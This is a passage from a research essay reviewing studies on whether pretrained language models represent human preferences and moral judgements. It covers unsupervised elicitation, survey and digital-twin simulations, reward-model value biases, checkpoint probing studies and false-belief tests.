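The results from Alpaca and Norm Bank are the best evidence here that base models contain usable judgements. However, a model that has only been pretrained may still have been trained on examples of how an assistant should answer. Developers may add instructions and worked answers late in pretraining, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3, and the web now contains many conversations with AI assistants. A base model could have learned from these what a helpful response looks like. It would then be repeating a standard set by earlier developers and their annotators, and would not have needed to infer from ordinary writing what people want.

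The test questions may also have been in the training text. ETHICS has been public since 2020, and some of its longer commonsense cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and strangers vote. ICM also did best on commonsense questions. Nobody outside Meta can search Llama's training text for the test questions, but Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a model from the OLMo family, whose training data the Allen Institute publishes, so someone could check there.

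Wen and colleagues give several reasons not to worry much about leaked answers. One is that the Llama base models did badly when asked directly. I don't think this is a good reason. Shrivastava and colleagues found that one randomly labelled example is enough to fix the problem on Alpaca, so a model that had memorised the answers might also have done badly because of the format. A better reason is that the comparisons in the Claude experiment were not in Claude's pretraining data, so memorised answers can't explain that result, although instruction-like text in that data still could.

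### When another concept stands out more

ICM can find a concept only if that concept stands out to the model among the ways of sorting the examples. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, using a made-up preference that counted whichever poem mentioned the sun as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Unlabelled judgements can't settle whether a particular owner minds if her jigsaw is moved. This is hardly a fault, since no method could have guessed a private taste that nobody mentioned.

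A more worrying failure occurs when a different concept stands out and the method finds that one instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to cause this in Llama base models. They didn't run ICM, but they tested a related method that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, along with several kinds of probe. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy, whereas extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points.

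In another test, the researchers asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth, even though the prompt specified factual correctness.

The same thing could easily happen with preferences. Someone who asks which plan the owner wants might instead get labels for which plan sounds more polite, or which one the prompt's writer seems to favour. These labels usually agree with what the owner wants, so a test like Alpaca might not reveal the mistake.

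Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims middling scores. All the unsupervised methods, and those trained on easy labelled examples, were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. People also disagree about many everyday preferences, including whether it is kind to hand someone an overdue bill just before her guests arrive. A planner that relied on such scores would get a confident answer whether or not people agree.

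## How closely the judgements match real people, and which people

A model that agrees with the labels in Alpaca or Norm Bank has learned what a typical annotator approves of, but the owner of the jigsaw may not be typical. Social scientists have started to compare language models with real people more directly, because a model that predicts people well could stand in for them in surveys and experiments. Some studies ask how a whole group's answers will divide, and others ask what one particular person will answer. (All of them take answers and choices at face value, so they don't touch Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.)

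People don't always give the same answer twice, so a fair test should compare a model's accuracy with how well people match their own earlier answers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions and repeated 88 of the questions at least two weeks later. They measured accuracy by dividing the gap between two answers by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1, so a 6 instead of a 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83. People's second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy.

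### Predicting how a group will answer

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model reads a question and a description of the group that answered it, then predicts what share picked each option. Its score depends on how much it improves on a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

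score = 100 × (1 − model's error / uniform guess's error)

The error is half the sum of the differences between predicted and actual shares. Suppose 80% of people would want the jigsaw kept in one piece and 20% wouldn't care. A uniform guess has an error of 0.30. A model that predicts 68% and 32% has an error of 0.12 and scores 60. A model that predicts 100% and 0% is right about the majority, but its error is 0.20 and it scores only 33. (For stability, Hu and colleagues divide by the average uniform error across a dataset.)

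The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones generally scored higher, so today's models would probably do better. The models were best at predicting opinions and attitudes, and worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. This suggests that they predict stated preferences better than revealed ones, although many of the choices were hypothetical.

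A newer model still made large errors. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with three of the centre's own surveys, which had samples of 3,398 to 6,700 people (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The researchers gave the model a profile of each real respondent and had it answer in that person's place. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages were off by 12 points on average. By comparison, two random samples of 3,400 people would typically differ by about one point on an evenly split question.

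Some of these errors arise because a model's pretraining text stops at some date, and people can change their minds after it. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), the simulated public gave President Trump 46% approval in both January and April 2026, while real approval was 37% in January and 34% in April. But Pew also found errors on questions that didn't depend on recent events.

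Models seem better at predicting how changing a question or message will shift the average answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites simulations that predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Simple methods can also do well on surveys, because questions with similar wording tend to get similar answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested three recent language models on a specialised set of questions. They did not always beat a baseline that used only this similarity. A good survey score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents what people want.

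### The typical answer and the spread of answers

Pew's simulated public favoured legal abortion by 62% to 37%, very close to the real 60% to 39%. But 23% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all cases, compared with 13% of simulated respondents, and 11% said it should be illegal in all cases, compared with 0% of simulated respondents. Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent gave.

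*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports the same weakness in economic decisions. It compares ordinary language models with "decision models", which developers fine-tune to give a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one test, 1,000 American households had said which of seven ways they would respond to a change in earnings, and the models had to predict their answers. The language models found typical answers about as well as the best decision models did. But seven of the nine language-model set-ups matched the spread of answers less well than giving every answer the same probability would have.

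Saxena and colleagues also used a field experiment in which real job applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. The share choosing the flexible job changed gradually as the wage gap changed, but the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other, as if all applicants would give up the same amount of pay to work from home.

Post-training may cause some of this uniformity. The pretraining penalty discourages a model from ruling out any answer that people give. If 11% of people give an answer and the model assigns it a probability of 0.1%, the penalty is 6.9 each time the answer appears, compared with 2.2 if the model had assigned it 11%. Preference training, in contrast, can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose a base model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, the first has a reward one point higher, and β, the weight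 of the penalty for drifting from the base model, is 0.25. The formula for the KL-regularised policy multiplies the odds of the first answer by e⁴, or about 55, and the split becomes 99 to 1.

Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They compared 13 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew. It disappeared at about the level of disagreement in a 76-to-24 split on a yes-or-no question, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions.

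The larger post-trained models still scored higher overall. The 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, for example, scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after post-training. The comparison isn't quite even, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages. The post-trained models did much better with stated percentages than with token probabilities. Such a model may therefore be able to report that people disagree even when its own answers hardly vary.

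### Predicting one person

A "digital twin" is a language model that answers as a particular person, using information about that person. *Twin-2K-500* reported that its twins answered questions held back for testing with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. The earlier *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), these agents matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as well as people matched their own, while agents given only demographic facts reached about 70%.

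The 85% average hides large differences between questions. When asked about public spending on health, the interview-based agents gave the person's own answer 70% of the time, which was 91% of the ceiling. When asked about spending on space exploration, they did so 33% of the time, about the same as choosing at random among "too much", "too little" and "about right".

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a tougher test. They invited people from the *Twin-2K-500* sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, and 1,784 of them did. Each twin was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had its person's answers to more than 500 questions in its prompt. The researchers also tested prompts with less information:

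| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers get 62.9% accuracy, so dividing a twin's accuracy by the ceiling overstates how well the twin does. If the 81.7% ceiling from the earlier questions also applied here, the full twins would close 63% of the gap between random answers and the ceiling, and a model that knew nothing about the person would close 56%. Most of the twins' improvement over random answers therefore came from knowledge of people in general.

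The correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people. Suppose two owners rate how much they would mind having a jigsaw moved, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which owner minds more. The full twins did better on this measure than the demographic ones, but their correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other set-ups, and the highest correlation they got was 0.232.

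The twins didn't match the human average especially closely either. Their average answer differed from it by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues say that makes it about as precise an estimate as asking ten people.

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. It did less well on other kinds of data. On SimBench it scored 8.5, which was higher than its base model but lower than the 16.6 that the same base model scored after ordinary post-training. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur performed worse than twins built on GPT. Centaur's success in psychology experiments is also weak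 evidence about pretraining, because the model learned from records of people's choices as well as from ordinary text.

Models also rely heavily on stereotypes when they imitate individuals. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people in three American surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the respondents' own. The ratio was highest for GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, so the problem won't necessarily go away with newer models.

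Adding randomness makes the simulated people less stereotyped but also less consistent. With one of the models, the usual ways of increasing variety cut test-retest reliability to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Bang and colleagues got a more realistic population by giving each simulated person a few lasting quirks, such as being more liberal on taxes than others in the same party. But they drew the quirks at random, so although their method shows how much real people vary, someone would still have to ask the owner how she differs from people like her.

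### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that it matters which pretrained network a developer starts from when building a reward model. This suggests that pretraining doesn't lead every network to the same model of what people want. They studied ten leading reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama 3 family or Google's Gemma 2 family. They had each one score single words as answers to 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. One version was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

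The researchers used a dictionary compiled by psychologists to sort 263 words into agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing, as one would expect if they were responding to what the words mean.

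The Llama and Gemma averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Llama result would rank agency words higher than a randomly chosen Gemma result would about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

A second dictionary, based on moral concerns, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher in both cases, which may reflect a tendency to rank those words highly whatever the question, rather than a value.

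Christian and colleagues then looked for the split in small versions of the underlying language models by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) gave to 82 nouns. They found it in both the post-trained and the pretrained-only versions. They also used a variant of the log-ratio reward to compare post-trained models of many sizes. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" for Llama relative to Gemma in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size, which fits poorly with the idea that larger networks converge.

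### How much preference data it takes to shrink the gap

The ten reward models came from several developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Gemma and Llama models, using the same settings and preference data for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from a collection called Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed much the same. The Gemma-based model had moved towards words like "choice" and the Llama-based one towards words like "families", but the gap didn't close.

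A second experiment used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. But a reward model built on Qwen, a third family, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and still differed from the Llama one after 106,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. The method used to train that pair was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and may also have preserved its leanings.

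These numbers don't measure how hard it is to override pretraining in general. The experiments started from post-trained models, so the initial gap included any effect of each developer's post-training. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, and training the whole network might have closed the gap with less data.

### What the split implies for convergence

Two pretraining runs produced different rankings of what is best in life, so pretraining does not converge on one answer at this level of detail. The two companies used different text, which is a plausible cause, but the models also differ in design and training method, and Christian and colleagues did not test these factors separately. They also had no human answers to compare with, so they can't say which model family is closer to what people think.

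The results give some support to the view that the models agree about nearly everything and differ only in emphasis. Among the ten words that Llama-based reward models scored highest, an average of 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 about agency. Gemma-based models had 5 and 0. So although the Llama-based models lean more towards freedom, their top ten still had more words about relationships. Other studies find strong agreement between models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models and ranked the models by how unusual their answers were. For 13 of the 15 most unusual models, at most 8% of answers were ones that no other model gave.

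Models can agree with each other and still be wrong about people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that two models agreed with each other 3.6 times as much as the ceiling set by human readers, and that newer models agreed with each other more than older ones did.

Another possible reply is that "the greatest thing ever" doesn't specify who is answering. Llama's and Gemma's predictions might match for a nurse or a libertarian, but the models might default to different people when the question doesn't specify one. Christian and colleagues didn't test this, but Pew ran a similar test by giving Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 the profiles of the same 6,700 people. *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 69% of the real public was dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70%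 of Opus's simulated public and 100% of GPT's. On whether most big issues have clear solutions, GPT was almost exactly right and Opus was off by about 30 points. So the two models differed even when given the same profiles, although post-training may explain some of the difference.

A difference in emphasis does little harm when one plan is better by every standard. All of these models would presumably save the jigsaw. The difference matters more when values conflict, for instance if the owner's sister wants to help her pay the bill and the owner would rather manage alone. An assistant might accept the help if it gives more weight to family, or decline it if it gives more weight to independence.

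### Whose preferences the models reflect

An early study of a base model suggests that pretraining text can favour one culture. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training text was more than 93% English. The researchers asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. GPT-3 presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and Angela Merkel's appeal for humanitarian treatment of refugees as a case for controlling immigration. It changed the values in United Nations documents much less, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the wording. The study covers a small number of texts and a model that no longer exists, and the researchers judged the summaries themselves, so it is better evidence that such changes happen than of how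 often they do.

Newer measurements also find a cultural skew. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2026 study that gave a standard questionnaire on national values to Jev, a popular decision model, and found that it defaulted to American values. *Probable but Not Valid* describes earlier work in which models answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The models' answers varied too little, and the direction of their bias changed from topic to topic, so a developer couldn't correct it by shifting every answer the same way.

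Models also predict some groups' answers more accurately than others'. Hu and colleagues had models predict the answers of particular groups on the questions where groups differ most. Scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by religious practice than for the whole population on the same questions, and 5.0 points lower for political groups, but only 1.2 points lower for men or women. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

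In Pew's surveys, the model's average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, and 15.1 for Black adults compared with 12.5 for White adults. The model often attributed a view that was fairly common in a group to nearly everyone in it. It estimated that 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the football World Cup, when the real figure was 43%, and that 86% of Democrats thought billionaires were bad for the country, when it was 45%. These errors come from a post-trained model, so we can't tell from them how much of the stereotyping was already there after pretraining.

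## Whether human preferences are modelled early or late in training

Post-training can use whatever a network learned about people during pretraining, even in the final week. The order of learning still matters, because it shows which concepts a network forms easily. Also, if a model's goals develop from concepts it already has, they could be based on a crude concept learned early, such as "what sounds nice", instead of a better one learned later.

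### What training rewards first

Gao thought that varied text would push networks towards modelling people, but in 2021 he expected this to happen late in training. Pretraining lowers the average penalty per token, and much of that penalty comes from common short-range patterns. Learning to write grammatically lowers it far more than learning to get facts right.

Suppose a 100-token message about the kitchen ends with "and she cried". Learning grammar and common word combinations might lower the penalty by 3 per token, or 300 in total. Learning that the owner would mind about her jigsaw might raise the probability of "cried" from 0.1 to 0.4, which lowers the penalty by ln 4, or about 1.4. With these invented numbers, learning grammar and word combinations lowers the penalty more than 200 times as much. Once the network has learned nearly all of these patterns, refining them further may lower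 the penalty by only 0.01 per token, or 1 in total, so learning about the owner then helps more.

Gao thought text might contain so many simple patterns that a network would memorise the name of every town, and learn to make typos exactly as people do, before it got better at reasoning. The network might never get past these patterns. If it did, abilities that depend on deeper regularities might improve quickly and with little warning, because the average penalty would hardly change. In the kitchen example, understanding the owner lowers the average penalty by only 0.014 per token.

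The case for early learning is that people's evaluations are among the common patterns in text. A hotel review that mentions a filthy bathroom will often contain "disappointed" a few words later. Learning which words go with approval or disapproval immediately lowers a network's prediction error, and the network can do this without modelling any particular person.

Both arguments can be right, since a network could learn the words for wanting and minding early in training and only later learn to infer what someone wants from a description of her situation. Researchers can test this by comparing checkpoints from different points in training.

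### Moral words and moral meaning

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a base model from the Allen Institute with about 1.5 billion weights. The checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, from step 0 to step 36,000. They cover only the first 3.5% of the model's training, or about 76 billion of roughly 2.2 trillion tokens.

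Each probe had to tell apart two versions of a sentence. The table shows when its accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, first reached 70%. The last column shows how well a simple classifier did given only which words each sentence contained.

| Difference between the sentences | Example | Step | Tokens read | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 96% | 86% |
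| A positive or negative word | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | lied to "protect" or "humiliate" her brother | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 77% | 63% |
| Grammar | handed "the finished" or "finished the" report | 6,000 | 12.6 billion | 77% | 59% |

The third row matters most for preferences. In each of its 200 pairs, the action stays the same and one or two fairly mild words change. The change may affect the motive, the person acted on, the consequence, or someone's role, as when a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent or a guilty prisoner. The probe passed 70% on these pairs after about 0.5% of the finished model's training.

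The order of the four rows is weak evidence of when the network learned each distinction, because it matches the last column exactly. The probe succeeded earlier when the sentences were easier to separate by their words alone. The network may have learned all four distinctions at a similar pace, with some being easier to detect with a probe.

The position of the third row is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson divided those pairs into training and test sets in four different ways. The probe reached 70% at step 4,000 in two cases and at step 7,000 in the other two, so grammar came first in half of the cases. The grammar probe was also at a disadvantage because it received activations averaged across each sentence. Averaging discards much of the information about word order, and some of the grammatical sentences differ from the ungrammatical ones only in word order. The late date for grammar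 is therefore poor evidence against Gao.

### A test that word lists cannot pass

A better test of whether the network uses context is to train a probe on three of the four kinds of pair and test it on the fourth, which shares almost no key words with the others. A probe that had only learned that "humiliate" is a bad sign could not use that to classify the example of the judge and the prisoner.

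In the finished model, the probe got 84.8% right on the kind of pair it had not seen. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, got 59.8%. On the pairs with changed roles, where words alone help least, the probe got 81%.

Reblitz-Richardson ran the same test on the earlier checkpoints. Accuracy was 55% before training, 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000. It levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000, after roughly 19 billion tokens, and was 83% at step 36,000. The finished model was trained on about 29 times as much text as the step 36,000 checkpoint and scored only about 2 points higher. So nearly all of the improvement came within the first 1% of training.

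The bag-of-words classifier is a weak baseline, though, because it has no information that "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant words. A network that had learned only how pleasant each word is could apply that to a new kind of pair without combining the words' meanings. Word pleasantness can't explain every pair, since giving bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, even though "hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy". But a classifier given each word's pleasantness would have been a stronger baseline.

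### What accuracy misses

A probe's accuracy can stop rising while the representation behind it is still changing. This limit applies to a 2024 study in which Qian and colleagues trained probes for five aspects of trustworthiness on 360 checkpoints of Amber, a model with 7 billion weights. Reblitz-Richardson credits them with establishing the method but points out that they tracked only accuracy. In OLMo 2 1B, probe accuracy on morally loaded words was about 94% at step 4,000 and barely changed afterwards.

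Reblitz-Richardson therefore added a measure called fragility, based on the smallest amount of random noise in the activations that pushes a trained probe's accuracy below 60%. A distinction that the probe can still detect under a lot of noise has a wide margin or is stored in several ways at once.

On this measure too, the network had done most of its learning about moral words by step 4,000. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the activations, the average amount needed to destroy the moral distinction barely changed, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. Without scaling, it fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which made the distinction seem to become easier to destroy after accuracy had levelled off. But the same amount of noise does more damage to small activations than to large ones. Typical activations in this model range from about 0.13 in the early layers to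 about 1.0 in the late ones, so noise of size 0.5 would swamp the early activations and only blur the late ones.

Fragility was more informative in a second experiment, in which Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of the model from the checkpoint at step 1,000. One copy was trained on fables and fairy tales, another on moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on non-moral text by Darwin. The probes were about equally accurate on all three, at 74% to 75%. With scaled noise, however, the copy trained on moral statements tolerated a noise level of only 1.37, compared with 1.75 for the fables and 1.87 for Darwin. The difference between the fables and the statements was only just distinguishable from zero. The result suggests that a network can memorise rules about right and wrong without forming a sturdier representation of either.

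The relations between moral concerns also formed early. In the study that compared probe directions for care, fairness and four other concerns, Reblitz-Richardson used the same 37 checkpoints. The average cosine between the six directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, before falling slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The network therefore seems to have learned something common to all six concerns within about 10 billion tokens, and then slowly begun to separate them.

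### Whether the probes find morality

That common element might be morality or a more general sense of good and bad. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested the second possibility in 14 fully trained models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs concern prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or the quality of evidence. A third group describes things and situations without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed.

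Liga and colleagues had already used other pairs to find the ten attention heads in each model that seemed most important for moral answers. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse phrase with that head's output copied from a run on the better phrase, and recorded how much the answer changed. They calculated what share of the total effect the ten heads accounted for.

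The models used the same heads to judge moral violations, such as cruelty to a child, and violations of other norms, such as carelessness about a tent. The heads' share on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other kinds of norm, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. If the heads were specialised for morality, this ratio should have been above 1.

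The heads had the same share on another set of phrases, in which something good or bad simply happens to a person, when the prompts didn't include "morally". This result is more directly relevant to preferences than the moral results are. The owner of a broken-up jigsaw is worse off even if nobody behaved badly, and an assistant needs to recognise that. The heads seem to help with this, but a general sense of what is good for people is not a model of what this owner wants.

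Other supposedly moral components responded mainly to a cue word. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many simpler features. In one model, 91 features that had seemed to detect moral content averaged an activation of 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally". When the researchers changed the last word to "typically", the average fell to 0.007. On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompts ended in "morally".

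The models still represented what kind of norm was involved. In 81% to 92% of cases, after five examples, they gave the highest probability to the standard the raters had chosen. Disrupting this information weakened moral judgements by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way.

These experiments used fully trained models, so they can't show what the early checkpoints of OLMo 2 had learned. The word "morally" can't explain the early results, because Reblitz-Richardson's example sentences don't contain it. But general evaluation could explain most of those results, and it is the safer description of what a network learns in its first 10 billion tokens.

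### What is left for post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows whether something was present by the end of pretraining, but not when it first appeared. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* makes this comparison for seven pairs of models. The researchers computed a direction for each of five moral concerns, then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern lay further along that direction.

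They did in all seven base models and for all five concerns, but the criterion was lenient. In the weakest cases, a post with the relevant label would score higher than a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Post-training then changed these directions differently across models. It made care stand out more in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and sanctity stand out more in Mistral 7B, but it made all five concerns harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B. It also made the Llama models more consistent. In the 8-billion-weight model, the share of layers where the moral posts fell on the wrong side of the comparison posts dropped from 33% before post-training to 4% after.

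The researchers also added the directions to the models' activations and measured how far answers to a moral questionnaire shifted. After post-training, the shift rose from 0.13 to 2.62 on their measure in Mistral but fell to between a half and a quarter of its former size in the Qwen models. Post-training can therefore greatly change a direction's influence, even when the direction already existed.

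Liga and colleagues found a similar continuity. They measured how much each attention head affected moral answers, and the pattern across heads in a base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with the pattern in its post-trained version. Both studies support the view that post-training mostly adjusts moral structure built during pretraining, though part of that structure may have come from instructions in the pretraining data.

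### Keeping track of what someone else believes

To predict what a person will do, a network has to combine what the person wants with what they believe, which takes more than a sense of good and bad. For example, the owner may want to pay the bill but look for it on the table if she doesn't know that the assistant has moved it to a drawer.

Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In one version for language models, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back and wants to serve the wine, and the model has to predict where he will look. The answer is the garage, because David didn't see Marta move the wine. If he had seen her, the answer would be the fridge.

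In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model throughout pretraining on 192 variants of such stories, which they confirmed were not in its training data. The model scored above 80% on a standard grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief stories, and its performance on them continued to fluctuate.

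That is nearly 30 times as much text as the 10.5 billion tokens at which probes detected moral meaning in context. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models differ in size and one study examined activations while the other examined predictions. A network may represent beliefs for some time before its predictions reflect them. The comparison with grammar avoids both problems, and it shows the order Gao expected.

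In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the same stories but also asked about plain facts, such as where the object was at the end and who had moved it. In the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, accuracy rose earlier and went higher on most of these questions than on the belief questions. This order makes sense, because working out that David is wrong about the wine requires knowing where it is.

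However, the model made some odd factual errors. It couldn't reliably identify who had put the object in its first location. It also made mistakes about the person who moved the object, even though that person always knows where it is. When asked where Marta "thinks" the wine is, it tended to favour the garage.

The word "thinks" seems to cause much of the trouble. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report accuracies at the end of pretraining, from which one can calculate how often each OLMo 2 model chose the original location. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would always choose it when the person had not seen the move and never when they had.

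| Weights | Story ends "goes to get": move unseen | Move seen | Story ends "thinks": move unseen | Move seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The 13-billion-weight model gets 94% of the false beliefs right when the story ends with "thinks", but it also wrongly chooses the original location 81% of the time when the person watched the object move. A likely reason is that people tend to write "David thinks the wine is in the garage" when David is wrong or may be wrong, and "knows" when he is right, and the network has learned this habit, which partly overrides the details of the story.

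Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation by computing a direction for "thinks" in the post-trained 7-billion-weight model. When they added this direction while the model read stories without the word, it did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. So a simple word pattern can persist after a deeper ability has begun to appear, and interfere with it.

### Small models and large ones

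"Early" can also refer to model size. An ability is early in this sense if a model with very few weights can learn it, even if learning it takes a lot of text.

By this standard, models learn moral evaluation early. OLMo 2 1B picks up moral meaning in context, and Reblitz-Richardson found much the same relations between the six moral concerns in the 7-billion-weight version. Liga and colleagues found attention heads for general evaluation in models as small as 1 billion weights.

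Models also learn to track beliefs late by this standard. In the table above, the smallest model barely distinguishes a person who saw the move from one who didn't. The largest distinguishes them best, with a gap of 58 percentage points when the story ends "goes to get" and 33 when it ends "thinks".

Making a model larger doesn't help unless it is trained on enough text. Rivière and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, however much text it was trained on. Only the 7- and 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 models improved, towards the end of the first and longest stage of pretraining.

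These thresholds are low for today's leading models. For instance, 300 billion tokens is about 5% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Gao also noted that larger networks learn more from the same amount of text, so a very large one might pass both thresholds sooner. Abilities that appear late in a small model's training may therefore appear long before a large model's pretraining ends.

### Wants and choices

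None of these checkpoint studies tests whether the network can infer an unstated want or predict which of two things a person would choose. The belief stories state what the person wants. For example, David "wants to put out the wine", and the network only has to work out where he will look for it. The moral sentences don't require a model of anyone's wants either, because most readers would agree on which version is better.

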